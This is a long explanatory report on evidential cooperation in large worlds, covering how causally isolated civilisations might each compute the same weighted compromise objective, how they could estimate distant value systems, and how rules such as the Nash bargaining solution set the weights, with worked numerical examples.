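# Computing a shared compromise objective without communication, under uncertainty about partners' values

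## What the traders must compute, and why it must be the same

Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) is a proposal about how agents who can never meet or communicate might still gain from cooperating. The universe may hold many civilisations so far apart that not even light will ever pass between them. If some of them care about what happens in the others' regions, each could spend part of its resources on what the others value, and all of them might end up better off by their own standards, much as countries gain from trade. They cannot enforce an agreement or ever check whether the others cooperated. ECL relies on the idea that a civilisation's decision to cooperate gives it evidence about what others who reason in the same way are deciding.

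Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, set out evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) at length under an older name, multiverse-wide superrationality. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, gave the first formal game-theoretic model of it. The rest of the literature is small. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a research organisation concerned with reducing suffering, keeps a reading list in its *Overview* (2017, since extended) of about two dozen papers, posts and talks, the latest from 2025. CLR adds in the newer version that ECL is not currently one of its research priorities.

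A trader here is an agent or civilisation that cooperates with others it cannot interact with. A value system is a set of goals that many traders may share. Since traders cannot agree on terms, each has to work out alone how much to do for each value system, and how much they all gain depends on how closely their answers match.

### The donation game

Oesterheld introduces the reasoning with a game adapted from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. A game master sends the same letter to 20 people, who may not communicate, and asks each to reply with C, for cooperate, or D, for defect. Each C adds $2 to every other player's payoff, while each D adds $5 to the payoff of the player who sent it. Each player cares only about her own money and learns from the letter that the game master chose the players because they reason similarly about such puzzles.

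If all 20 cooperate, each receives 19 × $2 = $38. If all defect, each receives $5. A lone defector receives $43, and a lone cooperator receives nothing. Whatever the other 19 do, a player gets $5 more by replying D, because her own C never pays her anything. Standard game theory therefore recommends D, and if all 20 players follow it, they receive $5 each.

If the 20 players are exact copies of one person, deciding in identical rooms, they will all write the same letter. Only two outcomes can occur, $38 each or $5 each, and a player who understands this has good reason to write C. She can infer the others' choices from her own, even though her choice doesn't cause theirs.

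Real partners will not be copies, so it matters how much similarity the argument needs. Let p be the chance that any one of the other players cooperates given that she cooperates, and q the chance given that she defects. Cooperating brings an expected 38p dollars and defecting brings 5 + 38q, so cooperation pays when p − q exceeds 5/38, or about 0.13 (own calculation). With a million other players instead of 19, the required difference shrinks to 2.5 in a million. Oesterheld makes the same point about a vast universe. Even if 99.99% of agents do not correlate with us at all, and each of a remaining billion becomes only 1% more likely to cooperate when we do, our cooperation goes together with 10 million additional cooperators. The donation game somewhat understates the similarity needed in large groups, because each cooperator gives every other player the full amount however many there are,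 whereas a fixed budget would be spread more thinly over more beneficiaries.

The correlation also weakens when a player gets a reliable forecast of the others' choices. Oesterheld imagines a postal worker, now nearly perfect at predicting replies, who tells a player as she hands in her C that 18 of the other 19 will defect. Her own choice now gives her almost no further evidence about theirs, so the argument for C fails. If every player hears such a forecast, nearly everyone defects and the forecast comes true. Civilisations beyond one another's reach have no such informant to weaken the correlation.

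Causal decision theorists, who hold that only the effects of an action should count, reject the argument. Oesterheld cites a survey of philosophers in which about 30% gave the causal answer to Newcomb's problem, the standard test case for the dispute, and about 20% gave the opposite answer. He also notes that a causal reasoner could bind itself in advance to cooperate with copies made from it later, but that this commitment would not cover agents in other parts of the universe. ECL therefore has little to offer causal decision theorists.

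### Where the partners come from

Trade requires partners who reason alike but want different things. Near-copies of a trader would mostly share its goals, which leaves little to exchange. In CLR's *Commenting on MSR, Part 1*, Lukas Gloor argues that a large enough universe virtually guarantees partners who reason as we do but have different goals, because how an agent reasons about decisions does not determine what it cares about. He observes that some people on Earth share values but disagree sharply about decision theory, while others agree about decision theory but disagree about values.

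The argument depends on traders with different values making correlated decisions, an assumption Gloor calls far from trivial. The details of reasoning that make two decisions correlate may also tend to come with similar goals. Oesterheld answers that an agent can follow a given decision theory while holding any values. That is plausible, but nobody has a settled method for measuring the correlation between two minds.

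Some distant agents might also tend to do the opposite of what a trader does, so that its cooperation is evidence that they defect. Oesterheld shows that this effect is limited. If A always does the opposite of B, and B the opposite of C, then A and C act alike, so three or more agents cannot all be opposed to one another. If cooperation is coded as 1 and defection as 0, the average covariance between pairs of n agents can be as high as 1/4 but no lower than −1/(4(n − 1)), which is close to zero for large n.

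A universe large enough to contain all these traders may well be infinite, in which case the sum of their utilities might not be finite. Treutlein avoids this problem by assuming a finite number of agents.

### One objective for everybody

In the donation game everyone can see which move is cooperative, but traders in different circumstances cannot. Oesterheld illustrates this with three players who reason alike and cannot communicate, but can send each other pieces of cake. Player 1 likes vanilla twice as much as strawberry and has one piece of each. Player 2 likes strawberry four times as much as vanilla and has three vanilla pieces. Player 3 likes both equally and has one strawberry piece. Suppose the pieces were redistributed so that player 1 had one strawberry and two vanilla, player 2 had one strawberry, and player 3 had two vanilla. If a piece of a player's less-liked flavour counts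 as 1, and either flavour counts as 1 for player 3, their totals would rise from 3, 3 and 1 to 5, 4 and 2.

Infinitely many other divisions would also leave all three better off, and some are better than this one for at least one player and worse for none. If player 1 then swapped her strawberry cake for one of player 3's vanilla cakes, her total would rise to 6 and player 3 would lose nothing. An outcome is Pareto optimal when nobody can make one value system better off without making another worse off. Several Pareto optimal divisions exist, and each player has to post her parcels without knowing which one the others are aiming for.

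Oesterheld's solution is to replace the question "what will the others send?" with a common yardstick. A utility function assigns a number to every outcome, such that an agent prefers whichever gamble has the higher expected number. Each value system has one. A trader who joins the compromise stops maximising its own utility function and maximises the compromise objective:

U = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

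The u's are the value systems' utility functions and the w's are their weights. A utility function has no natural scale, since multiplying all its numbers by 100 changes none of the agent's choices. A weight is therefore meaningful only relative to the scale of its utility function. For example, doubling the weight and halving the utility function leaves U unchanged. Multiplying every weight by the same positive number doesn't change how U ranks the options, so once the scales are fixed, only the ratios between weights matter.

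In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi gave the reason for using a weighted sum rather than a product or some more elaborate formula. Suppose that the compromise, like each value system, ranks gambles by expected utility. Suppose also that whenever every value system ranks one gamble at least as high as another, the compromise does too. Then the compromise's utility function must be equivalent to a weighted sum of the individual utility functions, with no negative weights needed. (Harsanyi's proof contained an error, which later authors repaired.) The theorem does not determine the weights, and a trader who put all the weight on its own value system would still meet both conditions.

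A trader who joins the compromise but tilts the weights toward its own values should expect the others to favour theirs. Oesterheld gives a similar example from the donation game, in which a character called Dennis tries the policy "cooperate, unless your name is Dennis". Dennis exempts himself because he wants the most money for Dennis. Each of the other players has the same kind of reason, so Dennis's choice gives him evidence that they will exempt themselves too.

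Oesterheld also thought that tilting would waste some of the gains from trade, meaning what each value system gets beyond what it would get if all traders pursued only their own values. Suppose two traders in symmetrical positions each sometimes have to choose between creating x for their own value system and slightly more than x for the other's. Both do better over time if each always chooses the larger amount. A trader who counts the other's utility at 0.8 of its own passes up every chance to help in which the other would gain less than 25% more than the trader gives up (own calculation). In 2017 Oesterheld was moderately confident that all tilted compromises fall short of Pareto optimality, but he had no formal proof.

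### Why the weights must match

Treutlein supplied a proof, for utility functions of a particular kind. A utility function is additively separable when it is a sum of separate contributions from each trader's actions:

uᵢ = uᵢ(what trader 1 does) + uᵢ(what trader 2 does) + …

Each term in the utility function depends on one trader alone. Someone who wants to maximize total happiness in the universe has a utility function like this, because happiness in one region adds to the total whatever happens elsewhere. The assumption fails for someone who cares about average happiness, and for Oesterheld's example of an agent with a coordination-dependent goal. That agent wants at least one proof or disproof of the Riemann hypothesis to exist somewhere, so a second proof adds no value. Treutlein concedes that the assumption excludes some notable value systems, including any with diminishing returns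 to a good across the whole universe.

If every uᵢ is separable, meaning that it splits into a sum of one term per trader, then so is the weighted sum U. Each trader can then maximise its own part of U without knowing what the others are doing. Without separability, traders who cannot communicate could hardly proceed.

The first half of Treutlein's Theorem 6 covers the case where all traders maximise the same weighted sum, U, and every weight is positive. U is a sum of parts, one per trader, so when each trader maximises its own part, the total is also maximised. Because every weight is positive, an outcome that was better for one value system and worse for none would have a higher U. No such outcome exists, so the result is Pareto optimal.

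Suppose traders weight the value systems in different ratios, and each can shift its effort in small steps, with the terms of exchange changing gradually. A trader who maximises a weighted sum stops shifting effort when the rate at which it can convert one value system's utility into another's matches the ratio of its weights. Traders with different ratios therefore stop at different rates, which leaves room for both value systems to gain. Say one trader can give up 1 small unit of utility for value system A to create 2 for value system B, while another can convert between them one for one. If the first makes that exchange and the second gives up 1.5 units of B for 1.5 of A, A and B each gain half a unit without either trader using more resources.

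Treutlein's formal proof works in the opposite direction, starting from a Pareto optimal outcome. Traders can randomise between actions, so the set of achievable totals is convex, and any Pareto optimal point of a convex set scores highest under some list of weights. Each trader's contribution must also score highest among its own options under those weights, because otherwise replacing it would raise the total. On a smooth frontier, though, only one set of ratios between the weights makes a given point the best one, so every trader must have used weights with those ratios.

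In a two-person example from Treutlein, Alice has 10 units of a resource and Bob has 5. Each unit that either of them spends on Alice's goals gives her 1 unit of utility, while a person who spends s units on Bob's goals creates √(2s) for him. If both spend only on their own goals, Alice gets 10 and Bob gets √10, about 3.16. Bob's last bit of utility then takes more than 3 units of resource per unit of utility, whereas Alice could have provided his first bit using almost none of her resource. Under the Nash bargaining solution, one standard rule for picking a compromise, each spends about 1.85 units on Bob's goals, and Alice ends up with roughly 11.3 and Bob with 3.8. They spend equally because only then does a little more utility for Bob take the same amount of resource from either person.

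The result is weaker when the trade-offs have corners. A trader choosing between a few distinct projects will make the same choice across a range of weights, so slightly different weights may do no harm. Treutlein expects the theorem to carry over to such cases "to some degree" but does not prove how far.

Straight-line trade-offs cause the opposite problem, because the same weights no longer determine the action. In another of Treutlein's examples, two traders can each create any pair of utilities that adds up to 1, and no trade gives both value systems 0. With equal weights, every such pair scores the same. If one trader picks (2, −1), expecting the other to offset it, and the other picks (0.5, 0.5), the second value system ends up at −0.5. This outcome is Pareto optimal even though it leaves the second value system worse off than no trade. Treutlein proves that the ambiguity disappears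 when utilities are additively separable and the set of achievable totals is strictly convex, meaning that its edge has no straight stretches. He doubts that the ambiguity would arise often in practice.

### Two value systems and a square root

A small example has all the features that the problem needs. Its numbers are this report's own calculations, and its square-root returns follow one of Treutlein's toy models. Value systems A and B have equally many holders. Each trader divides one unit of resources between A and B, and the utility it creates for each is the square root of the amount it gives. A trader who gives the share r to A creates a = √r for A and b = √(1 − r) for B. The pairs (a, b) it can produce satisfy a² + b² = 1 and form a quarter circle of radius 1.

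The holders are equal in number, so we can consider one A-holder and one B-holder. Without trade, the A-holder produces (1, 0) and the B-holder (0, 1), and each value system gets 1. If both traders maximise a + b, each splits its unit evenly and produces (0.707, 0.707), so each value system gets 1.414 from the same total resources. This 41% gain arises because the square root is steep near zero. An A-holder who moves 1% of its budget to B lowers its output for A from 1 to 0.995 and raises its output for B from 0 to 0.1.

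The gain from trade also depends on separability. If the square root applied to the total resources devoted to A anywhere, rather than to each trader's spending separately, each value system would get √1 = 1 without trade and √(½ + ½) = 1 with it.

Theorem 6 can be pictured on the quarter circle by drawing each trader's choice as an arrow of length 1 from the origin and adding the arrows. A trader with weights w_A and w_B chooses the arrow in the direction (w_A, w_B). Two arrows in the same direction add up to length 2, the maximum, and the total shrinks as the angle between them grows. Without trade, the arrows are at right angles. Identical weights do not ensure that both sides gain. If both traders gave A twice the weight of B, A would get 1.789 and B only 0.894, which is Pareto optimal but leaves B-holders worse off than if they had not traded.

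The example also shows how strong the correlations have to be. An A-holder who adopts the equal split learns that other A-holders and B-holders are both slightly more likely to adopt it. Each additional A-holder who switches lowers A by 0.293, and each additional B-holder who switches raises it by 0.707. With many holders on both sides, the trader's own contribution hardly matters, so switching benefits A as long as the trader's choice shifts the probability that a B-holder switches by more than 0.414 times as much as it shifts the probability that an A-holder does. Both shifts can be tiny, but switching would harm A if the trader's choice were strong evidence about traders who share its values and almost no evidence about those who don't.

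The example assumes that the traders already know a good deal. Theorem 6 also assumes that every player knows who the others are, what they can do and what they want. Civilisations that have never exchanged a signal know none of this, and each has to work it out alone, in roughly the following order. First, it must decide which agents are partners, excluding any whose choices do not correlate with its own or who do not care about distant regions. It must then estimate what its partners value and how common each value system is, and turn these estimates into weights by a rule that the others could also arrive at. Finally, it uses its resources in whatever way scores highest on the compromise objective in its own region.

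The last task is to check whether the result still holds when traders misjudge the weights. If they all misjudge them in the same direction, a shared error, the arrows stay parallel, but one value system can end up below its no-trade outcome, as happened with weights of two to one. If their mistakes differ, a divergent error, the arrows are no longer parallel.

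## Estimating which value systems exist and how common they are

A trader must first estimate what its partners value and how many of them hold each value system. Because it has never observed any of them, it must begin by working out which kinds of value systems could take part.

### Who belongs in the compromise

Oesterheld sets five necessary conditions for including a value system in the compromise. Its holders must care about states of the world, and about regions where other traders live. Other traders must be able to work out what the holders value and have some power to promote it. Finally, everyone must be better off if all cooperate.

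Trade works through outcomes, so an agent that cares only about its own mental states or conduct gains nothing from it. For example, someone whose only ethical rule is "I must not lie" gains nothing when a distant civilisation becomes more honest. Few humans are like that. Many people who refuse to lie or kill also want less lying and killing elsewhere, and a distant trader can help bring that about. In a survey of philosophers that Oesterheld cites, only 23.6% called themselves consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, and 44.1% chose rule-based or virtue-based ethics. Yet 68.2% would pull the switch in the standard trolley problem, killing one person to save five.

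Requiring concern for distant places excludes more agents, including egoists and anyone who dismisses other universes as too absurd to matter. Oesterheld infers that most people are somewhat altruistic but care more about what is near, because they would save a child drowning in a nearby pond but give little to charity and prefer local causes when they do give. Even when people care about distant places, only their preferences about distant things count. For example, a father may favour legal cannabis but hate to see his daughter smoke it, and a distant trader can ignore his feelings about his daughter.

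The most problematic condition is that others can know a value system. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argues that human values are fragile, meaning that an agent that understood them almost completely could still create a future of almost no worth to us. If it missed our dislike of boredom, for example, it might replay one pleasant experience forever. If other species' values are equally fragile, acting on rough guesses about those values would do them little good. Oesterheld thinks Yudkowsky overstates the point, because a universe of repetitive happiness is still much better than one full of suffering, though he acknowledges that his own values may influence this judgement.

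Oesterheld also points out that a trader has an easier task than an AI designer, who must capture the values of one particular species or group. A trader only has to benefit many other traders, whoever they are. A slightly wrong estimate of their values will still match someone's if value systems fill a compact region, but not if they form small clusters with empty space between them. Oesterheld expects different histories on other planets to fill some of these gaps. Few people on Earth combine the moral rules of the Bible with those of the Quran, but on some other planet the Bible may prescribe fasting during Ramadan. This example is persuasive about variations on human religions, but it gives no reason to think that the values of a very different species are close to ours.

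A given trader can't help every value system. Oesterheld gives two hypothetical examples. The Namuhs care only about their own species, which can't exist under our physical laws, and a group of extremely able mathematicians want new theorems but would find nearly all of ours before we did. The holders of such values can still gain from the compromise if other traders are able to help them, as some may be, but they have little reason to join if nobody can.

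Whether everyone can come out ahead depends on how resources turn into value. Oesterheld describes a queen who wants only paperclips and a king in another universe who wants only staples, each with 100 tons of steel. Each ton that one of them uses for the other's product is a ton less for their own, so trade gains them nothing. If production became more efficient with scale, sharing would make both worse off. The even split in the square-root example helps only because returns diminish. With constant returns, each value system's total would stay at 1, and if output grew with the square of the resources, it would fall to 0.5 (own calculation). Oesterheld expects pure conflicts over resources to be rare, because most resources suit some goals better than others and many goals are compatible.

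A trader must also decide what the holders of a value system want. Someone who asks for a glass of water, not knowing it is poisoned, would drop the request if she knew. Oesterheld would correct other agents' preferences in whatever way they themselves would endorse, but he admits that finding this out for distant agents seems very difficult. A trader may also "correct" others' values until they resemble its own. Oesterheld, who worries about the suffering of wild animals, is tempted to think that environmentalists would change their minds if they learned more about it. Environmentalists might think that he would change his if he spent more time contemplating nature's beauty. Each side would then count the other among its supporters, and their errors would diverge.

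### Evidence from a single planet

According to Oesterheld, a trader can estimate what distant agents value by surveying its own civilisation, or by studying the processes that produce values and predicting what they would produce elsewhere. He suggests starting with a list of human values and asking, for each, whether biological and cultural evolution tend to produce it or whether it is an accident of our history.

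The most direct human evidence comes from people drawn to this kind of reasoning. Survey data on philosophers are almost worthless here, because the strongest correlation that Oesterheld reports between the non-causal answer to Newcomb's problem and any other view is 0.15, which accounts for about 2% of the variation (own calculation), and that view is an affinity with Wittgenstein. In 2012 and 2013 surveys of LessWrong, an online forum about rationality, about ten people gave the non-causal answer for each one who gave the causal answer. Members of that forum and related communities were overwhelmingly liberal and cared more about animals than the average person in Western industrialised countries. But they may have picked up their decision theory and their moral views from the same discussions, in which case the combination is little evidence about other planets. Oesterheld calls this evidence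 very weak and adds that early adopters are often unusual, as computer users were in 1970.

Humans in general make up a larger sample. Paul Bain and his colleagues asked people what society would be like in 2050 if, for example, marijuana became legal or the share of atheists grew. Participants supported a change when they expected it to make people more caring and moral. Their expectations about competence, crime or economic development mattered much less. If people judge distant civilisations in the same way, a trader might do better to promote kindness than wealth. Oesterheld uses the finding only as an illustration, because the researchers did not ask about overall welfare, for which kindness may have been a proxy, and social psychology results often fail to replicate.

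Biological evolution is evidence about the values of many more civilisations, since almost all agents are evolved beings or descend from them. From this evidence, Oesterheld is reasonably confident that many extraterrestrials care about satisfying the preferences of some other agents, for instance those who are innocent and can return a favour. He also expects civilisation-building species to have a separate, abstract way of thinking about distant things, because toolmaking, language and farming all required it. For more detail, he refers readers to the literature on evolutionary psychology, and he warns against inventing stories about why some human practice must be universal.

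Cultural evolution may help show which members of a civilisation come to accept ECL. Oesterheld suggests that people with unusual values have more to gain from cooperation, and that people accept the idea more easily if they are philosophically curious or already think of goals as utility functions, as game theorists and AI researchers do. These guesses are more about temperament and profession than about values, and he says most of them apply mainly to civilisations like ours.

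Eight billion humans share their ancestry and much of their history, so as evidence about other civilisations' values they come close to a single observation. Suppose a trader starts by treating every fraction from 0 to 1 as equally likely to be the share of civilisations in which some value is widespread, then finds the value widespread at home. The expected share rises from 1/2 to 2/3, with a 95% range from 16% to 99% (own calculation). Even this overstates the evidence, because the trader chose which value to ask about after seeing it at home. Evolutionary theory can narrow the range for a value as general as reciprocity, but it can hardly settle whether more civilisations care about happiness or about the satisfaction of preferences.

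### Expansion and artificial minds

Counting how many agents hold each value system would also be misleading, because some traders control far more resources than others. Oesterheld notes that some civilisations may destroy themselves, or choose not to settle space, before they shape much of their region, and that their values should receive less weight. Buhler (2023), in *What values will control the Future?*, argues that if some values make a civilisation better at expanding, those values should be more common among the civilisations that end up with the most territory. He also gives reasons to expect that our own successors will not care about suffering. If he is right, a survey of present-day humans would overstate how much of the universe's resources compassionate traders control, although nobody knows how strong this selection is.

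Many of the most powerful traders may be artificial. Oesterheld expects long-lasting civilisations to build superintelligent AI eventually, and since it may be hard to give an AI the intended goals, its values may differ from its makers'. Finnveden's 2023 essay *Implications of ECL* concludes that ECL gives us reason to care more about what evolved aliens and misaligned AIs (those with goals their makers did not intend) want for the universe at large. Evolutionary theory is the one source of evidence that applies to nearly all biological civilisations, but it helps much less with misaligned AIs, which may control a large share of the resources, because a goal that arose by accident in a machine need not be connected to kinship or reciprocity.

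Bostrom's *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024) offers a way to avoid listing value systems one by one. It suggests that there may be norms based on the preferences or agreements of a "cosmic host", the entities whose wishes prevail at the largest scale, and that we may have moral and prudential reasons to build superintelligence that conforms to them. If the most powerful agents want similar things, this would make a trader's task much simpler. *What can we say about the cosmic host* (2026) objects that the idea rests on poorly grounded assumptions about what motivates advanced AI, whether aliens are rational and want to expand, and whether such different minds would come to think alike. A trader who tried to infer AI values from what makes AIs powerful would need much the same assumptions.

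In *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, DiGiovanni (2025) sketches a model of decision-making in which agents are plausibly much more correlated with those who share their values than with those who don't, and he doubts that ECL should guide humans or early AIs. If he is right, an A-holder learns little from the number of B-holders, because the relevant ones are those who decide as she does. Better evidence about aliens would not answer this objection. In the square-root example, she would lose by cooperating if her influence on B-holders fell below 0.414 times her influence on other A-holders. Oesterheld expected some correlation between values and ways of deciding, but he thought it very unlikely to be strong enough to matter much.

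### Counting only the values seen on Earth

In CLR's *Commenting on MSR, Part 2*, Lukas Gloor suggests avoiding guesses about aliens by including only value systems that we can observe on Earth. He would weight each one by how many of its proponents take ECL seriously and how influential those proponents are. He would then flatten the distribution to bring it closer to what we would expect without founder effects (the lasting influence of whoever happened to take up ECL first). Surveys of moral intuitions, perhaps including those of ECL's sceptics, could guide this correction. These are the first steps of a longer procedure for choosing what to work on.

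Gloor had defended the restriction to Earth in the first of his CLR posts. He argued that our world probably resembles some other inhabited worlds, just as a randomly chosen television channel probably resembles some other channels. We might as well ignore regions completely unlike ours while we can say nothing specific about how they differ. The analogy supports only the claim that some worlds resemble ours, which is enough for his argument if traders in unfamiliar worlds also serve the value systems they know, so that each family of similar worlds forms its own compromise.

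Flattening requires the most judgement, because Gloor doesn't specify how far to flatten. Suppose that 90% of the people on Earth who take ECL seriously hold A and 10% hold B, while a survey of the whole population finds the two equally popular. Averaging the percentages gives 70% and 30%. Averaging the odds, by taking the geometric mean of 9 to 1 and 1 to 1, gives 3 to 1, or 75% and 25% (own calculation). Two careful traders with identical data could therefore arrive at different estimates. A survey can correct for which humans happened to take up ECL first, but not for accidents that shaped the whole species, because all its respondents are human.

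### Whether to include more value systems

Gloor argues that leaving out alien value systems need not be a loss, because a wider compromise is not always better. It brings in more traders who will help, but each divides its attention among all the value systems included, so the share each one gets shrinks as more are added. Thinking about unfamiliar values also takes effort. He concludes that the best partners are value systems we already know well, and that the number of possible partners is no reason to bet heavily on ECL.

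Suppose the square-root example has n equally common value systems with one holder each. If they all cooperate, each trader gives 1/n of its resources to every value system, and each value system receives n × √(1/n) = √n. Dilution is therefore no reason to keep the compromise small, because the number of contributing traders grows as fast as each trader's share shrinks. With diminishing returns for each trader's spending, the gains keep growing. Gloor grants something close to this when he says that with unlimited computing power a maximally inclusive compromise would be best.

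His case depends on how many resources learning takes. Suppose every trader must use a fixed share of its resources to study each value system other than its own. The table shows how much each value system then receives, where 1 is the amount it would receive without trade (own calculation).

| Value systems included | Learning is free | Each costs 1% of resources | Each costs 5% of resources |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
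| 2 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.38 |
| 5 | 2.24 | 2.19 | 2.00 |
| 10 | 3.16 | 3.02 | 2.35 |
| 20 | 4.47 | 4.02 | 1.00 |
| 50 | 7.07 | 5.05 | more than the whole budget |

If studying each value system takes 5% of a trader's resources, the best compromise has 10 or 11 members, and with 20 members the research uses up the entire gain. At 1%, the best size is about 50. In this model, one more value system is worth adding only if studying it takes a smaller share of each trader's resources than the value system would then receive.

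This supports Gloor's view for people with little time and poor evidence, who might need far more than 5% of their effort to study an alien value system. They can learn about familiar values with almost no effort. A galaxy-wide civilisation would need only a negligible fraction of its resources for the same research, so the case for a compromise that covers few value systems weakens as traders gain resources. The example also favours inclusion somewhat by assuming that the value systems are equally common, because a rare one would add fewer helpers for the same research effort.

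### Value systems that nobody can guess

Some value systems will occur only to the agents who hold them. Gloor lists how well known a value system is as an asymmetry between traders, since many civilisations have presumably thought of simple ones such as utilitarianism, which aims at the greatest total welfare, while few know the parochial ones. A value system that no one else thinks of gets no weight in the compromise, and its holders lose if they cooperate anyway.

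Suppose the example also has a third value system, C, and each of the three has one holder. The A-holder and the B-holder have never thought of C, so they split their resources between A and B. If the C-holder splits its resources equally among all three, C receives 0.577, compared with 1 without trade, while A and B each receive 1.99 (own calculation).

C fails Oesterheld's condition that others can know a value system, but a C-holder can't tell whether others have thought of C. Suppose it believes that each of the other two has included C with probability q and, if so, also splits three ways. C can then expect 0.577 × (1 + 2q), which exceeds 1 only if q is above 0.37 (own calculation). A C-holder who stays out because it puts q lower is following a rule that anyone could adopt, to join only if others are likely enough to have guessed your values, so it isn't making an exception for itself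 as Dennis did in the donation game.

Some human values are probably in C's position when seen from elsewhere. Oesterheld is sure that extraterrestrials in general care less than humans do about the Bible or the United States. Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph divide morality into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Loyalty, authority and sanctity usually attach to a particular group, its leaders and its holy things. A distant trader who promotes them at home therefore strengthens the wrong group, and may even do harm by the standards of the people it means to help. Care and fairness are easier for others to promote, although people disagree about what is fair.

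Someone with a parochial value can still gain from compromise if she also cares a little about something that others value. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* describes a society of a million people who can each fill a galaxy with either simulations of themselves or something that everyone values. A person who values a galaxy of the shared good a thousandth as much as a galaxy of simulations of herself gets 1 unit of value if everyone chooses simulations and 1,000 if everyone chooses the shared good (own calculation). Oesterheld similarly argues for moving resources towards concerns that many traders share, which are also the easiest to guess, but notes that agents who care only about their own idiosyncratic goals would lose.

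### The objection that nobody knows enough

Many people have told Oesterheld in conversation that traders should pursue only their own values, because we will never be sure enough how common any other value system is to spend resources on it. His main reply is that we don't know how common our own value system is either. Someone who grew up on a planet where everybody agreed might be justified in giving little weight to any other specific value system. But people on Earth disagree, and whatever a person values, there are probably other value systems about as common as hers. She has no prior reason to think that hers is more common in the universe than those are.

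The reply succeeds against the objection as stated. If the evidence on two value systems is equally poor, the uncertainty gives no reason to favour either. A reader commenting on the essay *Acausal normalcy* goes further and says that one's own values are one sample among countless others and should inform one's actions only to a very minor degree. A trader's own values are still some evidence about other traders' values, so traders with different values will make different estimates.

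But the reply concerns how common value systems are, and traders are also uncertain about what would benefit them. A trader usually knows much better what serves its own values than what serves anyone else's. Suppose that in the two-value example, a trader's efforts for the other value system achieve only a fraction e of what a well-informed trader would achieve. With equal weights, each trader maximises the compromise objective by giving the other value system a share e²/(1 + e²) of its resources, and each value system then gets √(1 + e²) times what it would get without trade. If e is one half, each trader spends 20% of its resources on the other and both gain 12%. If e is one tenth, each spends 1% and both gain half a percent. If traders split their resources evenly regardless of e, they would do worse than without trade whenever e was below 0.414 (own calculations). So in this example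 uncertainty never justifies ignoring other value systems altogether, but it can justify spending nearly everything on one's own, which in practice comes close to what the objectors recommend.

Oesterheld's other reply is that some actions help other value systems without requiring knowledge of them. A trader can try to ensure that future superintelligent AIs cooperate in this way, expecting them to understand distant values far better than we do. In *How ECL changes the value of interventions that broadly benefit distant civilizations*, Finnveden studies a related class of actions. He models many civilisations, each with its own values, to examine how much more ECL should make us care about benefiting a wide variety of them. This approach is more defensible for present-day traders than trying to serve a particular alien value system. But it assumes that the successors can learn what distant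 agents want, from evidence that may still come from a single planet, and that they will choose to act on it.

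## Turning uncertain estimates into weights

A trader that has listed the value systems and knows roughly how common each one is still can't write down the compromise objective, because knowing how many people hold a value system doesn't determine its weight. Utility functions have no natural scale, so a plain sum of them would favour whichever value system happened to be written in larger numbers. Oesterheld points out that dropping the weights and relying on comparisons of people's utilities only moves the problem to the choice of scales.

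Range normalisation, the obvious way to choose scales, can leave some traders worse off than no compromise, so Oesterheld rejects it. The method sets each value system's worst outcome to 0 and its best to 1. Oesterheld imagines a man who cares mostly about one state of the world that can very rarely be reached, and a woman who considers every state either good or bad, so that most decisions change the odds of a good one. On the 0-to-1 scale, nearly every decision matters more to her than to him. The compromise would serve her almost all the time, and the man would have little reason to join.

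### Three rules

Oesterheld prefers to work backwards from the result. A trader should choose the weights so that every participant expects the same gain, where

gain = (expected utility if all adopt the compromise objective) − (expected utility without a compromise)

To apply this equal-gains rule, a trader has to know what each value system would get without trade, what it would get under any weights the trader is considering, and how to compare one value system's gains with another's. Oesterheld leaves open whether the baseline should be a world in which only one participant stays out, rather than a world with no compromise, and whether gains should be proportional to the resources that a value system's holders put in. Without proportional gains, someone who knows that others with the same values have already joined might gain nothing by joining too.

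Weights that satisfy the rule may not exist. If the three players in Oesterheld's cake example know who owns which pieces, each flavour goes entirely to the player whose weighted utility it raises most. With two flavours and three players, somebody gets no cake unless two weighted utilities tie. Oesterheld suspects that suitable weights exist when expected gains change continuously with the weights, as they do in the square-root example.

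To apply variance normalisation, the trader assigns a probability to each possible outcome, calculates the variance of each value system's utility, and rescales the utilities so that all have equal variance. Oesterheld calls this a promising line of research and cites Owen Cotton-Barratt's proof that, under certain assumptions, only this normalisation gives all participants the same voting power, meaning roughly the same chance of changing which option comes out best. The trader doesn't need to know what anyone would get without trade, but does need a probability for every possible outcome.

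Treutlein prefers the Nash bargaining solution, the rule that divided the gains between Alice and Bob. With two value systems, it selects the achievable totals x_A and x_B that maximise

(x_A − d_A)^p_A × (x_B − d_B)^p_B

Here d_A and d_B are the no-trade outcomes, and p_A and p_B are the prior probabilities that a trader holds A or B. The weights follow from the slope of the frontier at the chosen point. Multiplying A's utility by 100 multiplies every candidate's score by the same number, so the choice of scale doesn't matter. Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten derived the exponents p_A and p_B for bargaining under uncertainty. With these exponents, a trader who sees one value system gets the same answer as a trader who sees two identical ones in its place. A trader needs to know the no-trade outcome, the range of totals that traders could achieve together, and the prior probabilities.

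Treutlein also considers the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each party the same fraction of the most it could gain. He objects that it ignores how many players share a goal. If two players share one goal, a third has another, and they have a surplus of 1 to divide, this solution gives half to each goal, while the Nash solution gives two thirds to the goal that two players share.

The table compares the rules on one of Treutlein's examples, in which three quarters of the traders hold A, one quarter hold B, and all face the quarter-circle trade-off of the running example. Without trade, three A-holders and one B-holder produce 3 for A and 1 for B. Together, these four traders can reach any pair of totals on a quarter circle of radius 4. The table's figures were calculated for this report, and those for the Nash solution agree with Treutlein's after rescaling.

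| Rule | A's weight, if B's is 1 | A gets | B gets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No trade | – | 3 | 1 |
| Variance normalisation, once per value system | 1 | 2.83 | 2.83 |
| Equal gains | 2.2 | 3.65 | 1.65 |
| Nash solution with prior probabilities | 2.4 | 3.69 | 1.55 |
| Variance normalisation, once per trader | 3 | 3.79 | 1.26 |
| Gains proportional to number of holders | 3 | 3.79 | 1.26 |

If a trader normalises once per value system, A gets no extra weight for having more holders, and those holders end up worse off than without trade. A trader who normalises this way could also double A's weight by listing two versions of A. Under the other rules, both value systems gain, but A's weight ranges from 2.2 to 3 times B's. A later section covers what happens when traders pick different rules.

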